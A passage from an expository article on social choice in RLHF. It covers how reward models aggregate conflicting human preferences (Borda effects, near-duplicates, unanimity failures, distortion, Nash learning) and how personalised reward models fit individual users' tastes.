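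It isn't obvious which response should win. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a similar example in which three of five people like blue best, but red wins the Borda count. The paper calls this result counterintuitive, yet two people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Borda count tends to favour responses that most people find acceptable. Its critics object that this rewards blandness, because a distinctive answer that some people love and others hate will lose to one that nobody minds.

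Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's share falls to 0.45 and C's rises to 0.50, so A wins with 0.55. One annotator can't achieve much this way, but a coordinated group could.

### Missing rivals and near-duplicates

Without C in the dataset, A would have won 55% to 45%. C could be a slightly worse version of B, since everyone ranks it immediately below B. Whether A or B scores higher then depends on whether the policy happened to generate a poor version of B when the developer was collecting responses.

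Leaderboards that fit the same model have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on answers from two anonymous language models, compares new and highly ranked models more often than others. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) warn in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that this choice of opponents could affect its rankings.

Near-duplicates are especially common in text, because a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose the policy produces nine versions of A, and people choose between them at random. Each version of A now has a Borda share of 0.51, while B's share falls to 0.505. B has lost its lead even though no one's preferences have changed, because it is now compared with A more often and with C less often.

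Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates and propose a weighted version that is. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. Nine paraphrases of A therefore split roughly the weight that a single A would have had. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. If A, B and C each account for a third of the space, B wins, as it did before the paraphrases were added.

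The remedy depends on how the developer measures distance between responses. The proof assumes that pick rates change smoothly as that distance grows, so two very similar responses must do about equally well against any rival. This assumption fails for near-identical responses with a decisive difference, such as two programs that differ by one bug. The method also only keeps the number of paraphrases from determining whether A or B wins, and doesn't establish which of them should win.

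### When everyone agrees but the score doesn't

If everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response should have the higher score. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences into group decisions, call this property unanimity or Pareto optimality. Every standard voting rule has it, and so does the Bradley–Terry fit when each response has its own free score.

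*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that unanimity can fail when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model. The table adapts the paper's counterexample, with invented names for the features. In it, 60% of people value detail and warmth equally, while the other 40% dislike detail and don't care about warmth.

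| Response | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Short | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short, reworded | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Just below 0 |

The groups rank the first three responses in opposite orders, so every pair splits 60–40 and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced. A weight of 0.27 on detail and none on warmth produces this spacing. The reworded short answer has slightly less detail and slightly more warmth than the original, so both groups prefer it. But the fitted model ignores warmth and ranks it lower. The unanimous comparison can't correct this, because the two short answers are so similar that reversing their order barely changes the loss. (In the full construction, the other responses have near-copies too, which keeps the weights almost unchanged.)

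Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure as a tradeoff among comparisons when the size of the weights is limited. When people disagree, large score gaps raise the loss by making the minority's picks very improbable, so the fit can't increase all the weights until every unanimous pair is in the right order. Comparisons between very different responses, or in directions that occur often in the dataset, have the most influence on the weights. They show that the same failure can occur even with a single person if the developer limits the size of the weights.

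A more flexible model can still violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree, and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, given suitable limits on the network's parameters. Their examples become more complicated as the model becomes more flexible. For a polynomial of degree d, the proof uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, placed so that the polynomial has no freedom left to correct the ranking of the unanimous pair. These results rule out a guarantee for all datasets, but they don't show that a large reward model will often make such errors on ordinary ones.

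Better data can restore unanimity, at least in an idealised case. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the logistic loss satisfies unanimity if the score is linear and the differences between compared responses all have the same length and are spread evenly across all directions. An even spread isn't enough if the lengths vary. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling each difference before computing the loss, which resembles NormBT's correction for distance. Spreading the directions evenly is much harder in a representation with thousands of dimensions.

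Switching to majority labels doesn't remove the problem. Ge and colleagues prove that any linear scoring rule that uses only which response the majority prefers must sometimes violate unanimity. They construct a different rule that follows both unanimous preferences and consistent majorities, but it isn't an ordinary loss that a developer could minimise. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether a reward model should always follow the majority. If two groups are nearly equal in size, a few people changing sides could switch the entire reward from one group's wishes to the other's.

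One proposal is to apply unanimity to principles instead of people. Many annotators rarely agree completely, but a developer may have only a few principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each can be treated as a voter. Unanimity then fails when a response gets a higher reward than another that is both more helpful and less harmful, which is hard to defend.

### How much welfare the picks can hide

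A better fit can't settle the choice between A and B in the first example because the rankings, like Ana and Ben's picks, don't show how much people care. Suppose everyone's utility runs from 0 to 1. If the 55% value A at 1 and B at 0.9, and the 45% value B at 1 and A at 0, the average utility is 0.55 for A and about 0.95 for B. If the 55% instead value B at only 0.1 and the 45% value A at 0.9, the averages become about 0.96 for A and 0.51 for B, even though everyone's ranking is the same as before.

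Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college and asks them whether they want to see information about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. Most of the students are well off and would slightly prefer to see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grants out, even though this hurts the students who need the money much more than it benefits the majority.

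Gölz and colleagues measure the possible damage by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility a method achieves. A distortion of 5 means that some population would have had five times the average utility under the best policy. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities between 0 and 1 and a rationality coefficient k that is the same for everyone.

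The trouble comes from the flat ends of the logistic curve. Take k = 10, and suppose 10% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining 90% value A at 0 and each of the others at 0.022. The minority picks A almost every time, and the majority picks it about 44% of the time, so A wins half its comparisons. All the other pairs also split evenly. A's average utility is 0.1, compared with 0.02 for each of the others. But if each person makes only one comparison, no method can tell which response is A. With a hundred responses to choose from, any method will almost certainly pick one with a fifth of A's average utility.

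Without a KL penalty, the bounds are as follows.

| k | Chance of picking an option that is better by 1 | Best guarantee any method can give | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

The middle bound, which applies when there are many responses and each person makes one comparison, grows in proportion to k/2. RLHF's worst case grows at least as fast as k and at most as fast as k². The guarantees are best when people choose erratically. At k = 1 the logistic curve is nearly straight over the relevant range, so averaging people's picks is nearly the same as averaging their utilities. As people become more decisive, their picks contain less information about how much they care.

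When a KL limit keeps the policy near its starting model, RLHF's worst case grows exponentially with k. Suppose k = 10 and nearly everyone values C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, while one person in 5,000 values only B. A is worth about 500 times as much as B on average, but B beats C slightly more often than A does, in 0.025% of comparisons rather than 0.022%. If C appears tens of thousands of times as often as A or B in the data, the comparisons with C determine the fitted scores, and B scores higher than A. If the starting model also almost never produces C, the KL limit leaves the policy to produce mostly A or B, and training favors B.

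Detecting a difference of 0.002 percentage points would take an enormous dataset, and a few careless clicks would hide it. The example works because the comparisons mostly involve a response that the policy can't produce. Sampling the compared responses from the starting model at least avoids the known exponential case, though Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get even then. In their analysis, DPO has the same distortion as RLHF.

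### Learning to win head to head

Nash learning from human feedback trains a model to predict what share of people would pick one response over another, instead of giving each response its own score. It then looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In practice, the policy usually trains against versions of itself. Raheja and Pochhi describe this approach for preferences that form a cycle. For one prompt, a fixed set of responses and no KL penalty, the resulting policy is what voting theory calls a maximal lottery, a probability distribution over responses that wins at least half the time on average against any other.

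Suppose 40% of people rank A, B, C, another 35% rank B, C, A, and the last 25% rank C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, since 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery gives A with probability 50%, B with 20% and C with 30%. Against a policy that always answers A, it loses by 30 percentage points when it gives B and wins by 20 when it gives C, so weighted by how often it gives each answer, it ties. It also ties with a policy that always answers B or always answers C. Borda count would choose B, the answer the lottery gives least often.

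If one response beats every other by majority, the lottery always chooses it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that when no such response exists, the majority preferences must contain a cycle. A cycle can also occur when there is a winner, among the responses it beats.

Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best guarantee in the table, with or without a KL limit and however the developer samples the pairs. The proof is short. Let U be the Nash policy's average utility and U* that of the best policy within the same KL limit. Because the logistic curve lies between two straight lines over the range of possible gaps,

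chance that the Nash policy wins − ½ ≤ k · (U / 4 − c · U*)

where c = (σ(k) − ½) / k. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against any permitted policy, including the best one, so the left side can't be negative. It follows that U* / U is at most 1 / (4c), which is 5.0 when k = 10.

This guarantee covers the worst case and doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot trained this way. In the first example, Nash learning without a KL penalty would always answer A, the response that 45% of people like least. In the Pell Grant example, it would side with the majority, just as RLHF does. Halpern and colleagues also note that exact copies of a response leave a maximal lottery unchanged, but near-copies may change it, however small the differences.

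### Keeping disagreement visible

Siththaranjan and colleagues take a different approach, which is to have the reward model report when its data disagree. They call anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model hidden context. This could be who the annotator was, or what instructions she had. Their distributional preference learning replaces each response's score with a range of scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s for each response, and predicts

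P(A over B) = Φ( (m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. This is a form of Thurstone's model in which the spread can differ between responses. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's, the model predicts that 92% of people pick A when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2. A second version gives each response a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

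The team tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They combined the two sets without labelling which was which for the reward model. They then used the model to score pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A cautious score, the 1st percentile of the predicted range, penalised responses on which the data conflicted.

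| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score levels | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score levels, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

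The new models did worse than the standard one on jailbreaks until the team used the cautious score, so the benefit came from penalising disagreement. With that score, the version with score levels made roughly half as many errors as the standard model, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by two percentage points. The team measured only the reward model's choices between prepared responses and didn't train a chatbot on it.

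The method also detected a conflict in the combined data. The team calculated how much of the variation in scores came from differences between responses rather than the spread within each one. For the mean-and-spread model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on both together. A developer could use a low value as a warning, though it doesn't identify the source of the conflict. Here the conflict came from two sets of instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method detects differences in personal taste. The cautious score makes sense for dangerous requests, but for a poem it would favour the bland answers that Borda count already favours.

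An ensemble, a set of reward models used together, can represent the opposing views themselves. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) requires the share of models that score A above B to match the share of people who prefer A to B. In the first example, a model that ranks A first, then B, then C, with a weight of 55%, and another that ranks B first, then C, then A, with a weight of 45%, together match all three pairs exactly, which no single score could do.

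The ensemble can be fairly small however many annotators there are. If a developer could draw 25 people at random and copy their preferences, the average squared error in the shares would be at most 0.01, a typical error of 10 percentage points. Drawing 100 people would halve the typical error. In practice, developers don't observe anyone's complete preferences, and the paper proves that finding a perfectly matching ensemble is computationally intractable in general. The paper's method instead adds one model at a time, training each on the remaining error. In experiments, the resulting ensembles matched the shares better than the best possible single score.

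The method doesn't need to know who gave which label, but it needs several labels per pair to estimate the shares. The models may not correspond to real groups of people, because different populations can produce the same pairwise shares. For example, every pair splits evenly if half the population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, but also if half ranks A, C, B and half ranks B, C, A.

The developer also has to decide how to use the ensemble. A chatbot could show several answers, combine them into one, let the user choose a viewpoint, or pick a model at random according to its weight. Random choice preserves variety, but in the first example it gives a person her favourite answer only 50.5% of the time, compared with 55% if the chatbot always answers A. Letting users choose would do better, if they know which viewpoint suits them.

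### How often the failures are likely to matter

RLHF has produced chatbots that people find useful, which may seem to conflict with these results. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that guarantees in social choice theory typically cover the worst case and ignore what real data look like. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) cautions that differences between elections and RLHF affect how the classical theorems apply. In an election every candidate is on the ballot, whereas a reward model mostly scores responses that nobody has compared.

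One explanation for RLHF's success is that people often agree. The voting rule hardly matters on a question with a correct answer. Halpern and colleagues write that pooled methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Annotators didn't diverge on most of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 pairs that Zhang and colleagues studied.

The pooled fit can still rank responses by average utility when people disagree substantially. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it does if people's deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. These assumptions would roughly hold if annotators differed in many small, unrelated ways. They fail when a few responses divide people sharply and the rest don't, as in the Pell Grant example.

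Strong stochastic transitivity, the condition that some language models' choices violated, provides another test, because Borda count and majority rule can conflict only where the population's pick rates violate it. If the pick rates satisfy it, a response that beats another by majority also does at least as well against every third response, so its Borda share is at least as high, whichever responses the developer sampled and however many paraphrases there are. The first example violates the condition. A beats B, and B beats C every time, so A should also beat C every time, but it does so in only 55% of comparisons.

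Usually, only one person labels each pair. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities in this case. But one person's choice may not match the majority of the population, so the result offers limited reassurance about the people who didn't label the pair.

A developer can look for these failures by taking a few hundred prompts, generating four or five responses to each, and having many people compare every pair. The developer can then count how often the Borda winner differs from the majority winner, and how often removing one response changes the result. This is expensive, because telling a 55% majority from an even split takes roughly 400 labels per pair. With fewer labels, the developer should check, as with cycles, whether there are more conflicts than noise alone would produce. Prompts about politics, humour or personal advice seem the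 best place to start, since people are more likely to want different answers there than on a tax question.

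## Fitting preferences person by person

Suppose one user prefers detailed answers to brief ones with a score gap of 2, so she picks the detailed answer 88% of the time. Another user prefers brief answers just as strongly. A pooled model fitted to equal numbers of picks from both gives the two answers the same score and predicts 50% for each user. Its average loss is 0.69, the same as guessing. Fitting each user separately gives score gaps of 2 and −2 and lowers the average loss to 0.37, all of which comes from randomness in the users' picks.

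*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a game in which a player picks one of two responses and a randomly drawn user judges it. In the paper's example, a player who picks before knowing the user satisfies her 50% of the time, while one who knows the user can satisfy her 88% of the time. If everyone had the same tastes, knowing the user wouldn't help, and a model that distinguished between users would need more data for no benefit.

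Training a full reward model for every user isn't practical, because each one would need thousands of comparisons. A personalised reward model, whose score depends on the user as well as on the response, has to borrow most of what it knows from other people. (Distributional preference learning can detect that people disagree, but it doesn't fit anyone's individual preferences.)

| Method | What the developer needs from a new user | What the developer then fits |
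|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A description, or some past choices | Nothing |
| Group model | Her group | Nothing |
| Ideal point | Some choices | Her position among a few typical users |
| Hidden variable | Some choices | Nothing, because a trained network infers it |
| Shared features | Some choices | A short list of weights |

### Prompts, groups and ideal points

The simplest method is to put a description of the user, or some of her past choices, into a language model's prompt. *EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions. PersonalLLM retrieves similar past interactions as examples. SynthesizeMe has a language model write a persona that would explain the user's choices, then checks it against other choices she made. A user can read and correct such a description, which she can't do with a list of fitted numbers.

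The language model still has to work out what a user's choices have in common. When Barreto and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o ten of a user's choices, neither model predicted the user's other choices better than chance. But the users were simulated, and each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length and number of adverbs. Those preferences are unusual, and newer models may do much better with ordinary ones.

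Group models use a separate reward model for each group of users, such as an age band or personality type, so they need to know only which group a user belongs to. They help little when people within a group differ. If 60% of a group prefer detail and 40% prefer brevity, each with a reward gap of 2, the best group model predicts that a member picks the detailed answer 58% of the time. Its average loss is 0.68, barely better than the pooled model's 0.69.

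*PAL* (2024) treats each user as a mixture of groups. The model learns a few prototypes, which are points in a space that stand for typical ideal responses, and gives each user non-negative weights on them that sum to one. The weighted average of the prototypes is the user's ideal point. A neural network maps the responses and the ideal point into a common space, where a response's score is minus its squared distance from the ideal point. The usual logistic loss trains the prototypes, the weights and the network together.

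Suppose the space has one dimension, length in hundreds of words, with prototypes at 1 and 5. A user with equal weights has an ideal length of 300 words. A 200-word answer has a squared distance of 1 and a 500-word answer has one of 4, so the gap is 3 and she picks the shorter answer 95% of the time. She also prefers 200 words to 100. A single weight on length couldn't represent both preferences, because it would make longer answers either always better or always worse. An and Du trace ideal points to political science and psychometrics, where researchers have long used them to describe differences between people.

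### Inferring a hidden variable

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (2024) introduced VPL, a method that infers a user's tastes without fitting any parameters to her. An encoder network maps a few of her comparisons to a probability distribution over a hidden variable z, a short list of numbers. The reward model scores a response using a value of z drawn from this distribution. Training improves the predictions while penalizing the distribution for differing from a fixed standard one. The random draws make nearby values of z produce similar rewards, so a new user's z should also give sensible scores.

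The encoder can avoid the penalty completely by giving everyone the standard distribution. Then z contains no information about the person, and the model is pooled again. This is called posterior collapse. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) observed it in control tasks with many possible states and long sequences of actions. They also point out that VPL's encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons from each new user.

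A single z can also mix a user's lasting traits with the situation in which she made a choice. For example, she may want brief answers at work and long ones about her hobby. EpiPersona is designed to separate the two. It converts each past choice into a vector, replaces that vector with the nearest code from a limited set shared by all users, and combines the user's codes with the current request. In the paper's example, one person making a decision at work and another shopping online both want direct answers, so their choices should map to the same code.

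### Shared features with personal weights

A third approach assumes that everyone judges responses by the same few features but weighs them differently. For user u, prompt x and response y, the score is

r_u(x, y) = w_u1 · φ_1(x, y) + … + w_uK · φ_K(x, y)

where φ_1 to φ_K are the shared features and w_u1 to w_uK are the user's weights. Three teams proposed this model at about the same time in 2025. Barreto and colleagues call it a reward-feature model, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, call it low-rank reward modelling, and Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call their version PReF.

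The idea comes from recommender systems. A table of 1,000 users' scores for 10,000 responses has ten million entries. If five features explain the scores, the table can be filled in from five weights per user and five feature values per response, or 5,000 weights and 50,000 values in total. A chatbot can write too many responses for a developer to store feature values for each one, so a neural network computes them from the text. Developers can build this network by giving an ordinary reward model K outputs instead of one. Bose and colleagues kept an existing reward model fixed and trained only a linear map from its internal list of 4,096 numbers to the K features.

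Nobody has to name the features in advance. Training finds them together with the weights by minimising

loss = average over users of [ average over that user's picks of −log σ( r_u(picked) − r_u(rejected) ) ]

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a separate score for each person. The inner average, which Bose and colleagues use, gives everyone equal influence, however many comparisons they made.

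The model multiplies features by weights, which makes it harder to train than an ordinary reward model. Doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves all predictions the same. More generally, so does any invertible mixing of the features if the weights undergo the reverse mixing. Shenfeld and colleagues also found that the results varied a lot with the random starting values. They therefore start from a table of users' picks, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. A singular value decomposition finds the best approximation to this table as a product of user weights and pair features. Training then refines both, with a penalty on large weights to control the scale.

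The versions differ in which weights they allow. LoRe's weights can't be negative and must sum to one, so LoRe needs a separate feature for brevity to represent a user who dislikes detail. PReF and the reward-feature model allow any weights. As with any fitted score gap, the size of these weights depends on both the strength of the user's preferences and the rationality coefficient k, so it doesn't measure either one alone.

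The training has to distinguish between people to find useful features. Barreto and colleagues trained a reward model on everyone's pooled comparisons, then refit only its last layer to each new user. With ten comparisons per user, the refit models did no better than the pooled model. They conclude that a pooled model's features don't capture how people differ. Another possible reason is that the last layer has far more weights than ten comparisons can determine.

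### Fitting a new user

For a new user, the developer freezes the features and fits only that user's weights. This is ordinary logistic regression without an intercept, where the predictors are the differences between two responses' features. Unlike joint training, it can't get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and a new user answers ten questions. In five of them, the responses differ by 1 in detail only, and she picks the more detailed one once. Her odds of picking it are one to four, so her weight on detail is log(1/4), or −1.39. In the other five, the responses differ by 1 in warmth only, and she picks the warmer one three times, which gives a weight of log(3/2), or 0.41. If response A in a new pair has 1 more unit of detail and 2 more of warmth than B, the predicted gap is −1.39 + 2 × 0.41, or about −0.58,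 so the model predicts that she picks A 36% of the time.

Real pairs usually differ in every feature. The regression can still estimate each weight separately, as long as the features don't always change together. If every detailed response were also the warmer one, we could estimate only the sum of the two weights from her picks.

More features can describe tastes in finer detail, but they also require more answers. With 40 answers per user, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than six features. Barreto and colleagues needed about 32 features for their simulated users, whose 13 likes and dislikes were independent of each other.

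### How many people, and how different

To train the shared features, the dataset needs an anonymous code for each annotator. Given a fixed budget, it is usually better to recruit more people than to ask each person more questions. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the difference between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. For large datasets, the bound is roughly proportional to

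√( (within / n + between) / m )

where m is the number of people, n is the number of comparisons from each, "within" is the variance of the loss among one person's comparisons, and "between" is the variance of people's average losses. Increasing n shrinks only the first term, so even unlimited data from the same 100 people leaves some error. For example, suppose the variance within people is four times the variance between them, and the budget is 10,000 comparisons. Asking 1,000 people 10 questions each gives an error 63% smaller than asking 100 people 100 questions each.

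A sensible compromise is to collect at least a handful of comparisons from each of many people. By this formula, asking 10,000 people one question each would be best, but a single choice gives very little information about a person's weights, and the bound doesn't show that the weights can be estimated from it.

The teams disagree about whether several people need to judge the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues write that the features are poorly determined unless they do. They couldn't directly use PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people from 75 countries and various chatbots, because its participants judged different responses, so they added overlapping synthetic judgements from language models. Bose and colleagues trained on PRISM without such additions, using fewer than four comparisons per person on average. This presumably worked because their fixed reward model already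 represented similar responses in similar ways, so a judgement of one response carried over to others like it.

The annotators also need to differ in how they weigh features relative to each other. Suppose one annotator has weights of 1 on both detail and warmth, and another has weights of 2 on both. Their choices depend only on the sum of detail and warmth, so a model could fit both annotators by getting the sum right while getting each feature badly wrong. Choices from an annotator who liked warmth but disliked detail would reveal the error.

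*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves how user diversity affects the regret of a system that repeatedly shows users responses, observes their choices and refits its model. Regret here is the reward users lose when the response the system ranks highest isn't their best one. If the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the features could change someone's best response, the total regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. Otherwise, the worst-case regret of any learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. The diversity condition holds if the weights vary in every direction, which requires at least as many users as features.

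The theorem assumes a fixed set of users, and each user's best response must beat the runner-up by a minimum margin. It also assumes that the candidate models form a compact set (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its limits). Under these assumptions, the diversity condition may hold automatically, because an error that no user's choices could reveal apparently can't change any user's best response either. In the example above, confusing detail with warmth doesn't harm either annotator, because the model still predicts both of them correctly. The confusion would harm a newcomer with different weights, but the theorem doesn't cover newcomers. Kang's experiments are simulations with known weights, so they don't show how diverse real annotators are.

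### What anonymous picks can't reveal

In a dataset without annotator IDs, firm but opposing tastes can look the same as guessing. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that a developer can't tell different kinds of disagreement apart using such data alone, however good the estimation method is. These kinds include disagreement from people who would have called a tie, or refused to compare the responses, if the form hadn't forced them to choose.

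Asking each person to judge the same pair of responses twice helps distinguish people with opposing preferences from people who pick at random. If half the people prefer detail and half prefer brevity, each with a reward gap of 2, a person gives the same answer twice 79% of the time. If everyone picks at random, this happens 50% of the time. But repeated picks can't separate someone who finds two responses equally good from someone who can't compare them, if both pick at random. To separate them, the form needs different options for "equally good" and "can't compare".

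Raheja and Pochhi cite a related earlier result that pairwise comparisons can't reveal the mix of hidden types among annotators. Finding the mix requires rankings of three or more responses. In the earlier example, every pair splits evenly in both populations, so pairwise comparisons can't tell the populations apart. A single ranking from each person can, because B is always in the middle in one population and C is always in the middle in the other.

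A ranking helps because it links several judgements by one person. Three pairwise choices labelled with the same annotator code would do the same, so rankings seem necessary only when pairs can't be linked to the person who judged them. Developers who already collect rankings, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT, lose this link if they split the rankings into separate pairs without recording which pairs came from the same person.

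Kalra and colleagues propose Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L) as a way to use anonymous data. They designed it for simulated robots and vehicles, where people compare two recordings of behaviour. A network first learns to represent each recording as a list of numbers, without using the preference labels. P3L then subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's and applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which these differences vary most. It treats each direction and its opposite as two possible tastes, such as liking speed and disliking it.

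P3L doesn't recover the hidden types, and it depends surprisingly little on the crowd's labels. Swapping the preferred and rejected recordings reverses the sign of their difference but leaves it on the same line, so the labels affect the result only through the average difference, which PCA normally subtracts. If the crowd is evenly split, that average is close to zero and the labels hardly matter. The directions mostly show how behaviours differ, so one can take up a place on the list even if nobody has a preference about it. The new user's own answers show which differences she cares about.

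To fit the new user, P3L weights each direction in proportion to the exponential of the average log-probability it gives her answers. Suppose there are two opposite directions, and the recordings she prefers always score 2 higher along the first than the ones she rejects. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12. Because the formula uses an average, a hundred such answers would give the same weights as one, so the model's confidence doesn't grow as evidence accumulates.

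### Cold start and the choice of questions

A new user has answered no questions yet, which is known as the cold-start problem. Ordinary logistic regression still fails after her first answer, because if she picks the warmer response, the best-fitting weight on warmth is infinite.

A penalty on large weights keeps a person's fitted weight finite even when all her answers agree. Suppose the penalty is half the squared weight, and she always picks the warmer of two responses that differ by 1 in warmth. Her fitted weight for warmth is 0.40 after one answer, 0.88 after three and 1.63 after ten, so the predicted chance that she picks the warmer response rises from 60% to 71% and then to 84%.

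PReF uses a penalty of this kind, which pulls the weights towards zero. Before her first answer, all her weights are therefore zero and every response gets the same score. Pulling them towards the average weights of the training users would be better, because she would then start with something like the pooled model and move away from it as she answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for fitting each user in isolation and for treating the fitted weights as certain. It infers a distribution over each user's weights instead. Meta-learning, another approach, trains the reward model's starting point so that the model adapts well to a new user from a few examples.

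Well-chosen questions also help, so Shenfeld and colleagues ask about the pair of responses whose score gap they are least sure of. Each answer adds P(1 − P) times the squared feature difference to the information about that feature's weight, where P is the predicted probability of the user's choice. Suppose the penalty contributes 1 unit of information about each weight, and the user has answered four questions about pairs that differed by 1 in detail only, with P close to 50%. The total information is 1 + 4 × 0.25 = 2 for detail but still 1 for warmth, so the next question should be about warmth. Their method, PReF, then generates two responses that differ as much as possible in the uncertain direction.

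In Shenfeld and colleagues' tests, 15 questions chosen by this method gave the same accuracy as more than 40 chosen at random. But language models supplied the answers, and real people may find it artificial to compare responses designed to differ in one respect. The method also asks about any uncertain weight, even one that would rarely change which response is preferred. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) goes further, with a method for robots that detects features a person's earlier teaching left undetermined, asks about them, and directs her attention to them while she compares two behaviours.

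### Components that people can read

Many different sets of features give the same predictions, so the learned features may not have clear meanings. Shenfeld and colleagues showed GPT-4 the responses at either end of each main direction and asked it for a label, getting names such as "Informal vs. Formal". They had built their dataset around a few known traits, so clear labels were more likely than on ordinary data.

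In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) train the components to be distinct from the start. Their reward model has several small scorers, called experts, and a router that initially sets each expert's weight from the prompt alone. To personalise the model for a user, the developer retrains only the router, on a few of that user's choices.

Three extra terms in the loss encourage the router to use few experts per prompt, spread the prompts evenly across experts, and make the experts' score gaps uncorrelated. The team tested this on the Stanford Human Preferences data, which covers academic, professional, cooking and fiction topics, without giving the model the topic labels. Among the 50 test examples with the highest routing weight for each expert, an average of 84.8% belonged to that expert's main topic, compared with 60.8% without the extra terms. For a question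 about crushing garlic before cooking, the cooking expert got 88% of the weight.

With the clearer structure, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%, slightly below the 70.7% of a single scorer. On RPR, a test of personalisation, retraining the router on 50 examples raised accuracy by 25.8 points with the distinct experts and by 9.6 points with the ordinary ones. This suggests that distinct components are easier to recombine. But the labels describe only where an expert is active, such as on cooking questions, not what it favours there. A user who wants to know why the model predicts that she likes long recipes would still need to look at how the expert scores different answers.

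### Using the fitted score

The easiest use of a personal score is to choose among finished responses. The developer generates several candidates, computes their features once, and ranks the candidates with the user's weights. Barreto and colleagues did this with up to 40 responses per prompt. This method works with any chatbot, even one whose parameters the developer can't access, but it can't produce a style that none of the candidates has.

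Another option is to guide the chatbot as it writes. Suppose the developer trains one policy for each feature, π_1 to π_K, all with the same KL penalty and starting model. If a user's weights sum to one, as in LoRe, the formula for the best KL-penalised policy makes her own best policy proportional to

π_1^(w_u1) × π_2^(w_u2) × … × π_K^(w_uK)

so K trained policies are enough for every possible user. For example, suppose a response has a probability of 4% under the detail policy and 1% under the brevity policy. For a user with a weight of 0.25 on detail and 0.75 on brevity, the product is 1.4%, before rescaling so that all responses sum to one. The formula is exact for whole responses. In practice, a system combines the policies' probabilities one word at a time, which is only an approximation, and it has to run all K policies at once.

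A developer can also train a policy on one user's score. Kalra and colleagues do this with reinforcement learning, which is feasible for a small simulated robot but would take too much compute for a chatbot with millions of users. Bose and colleagues show that the shared-feature idea also works without a separate reward model, by fitting the policy directly to preferences as DPO does.

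## What personalisation gains and what it risks

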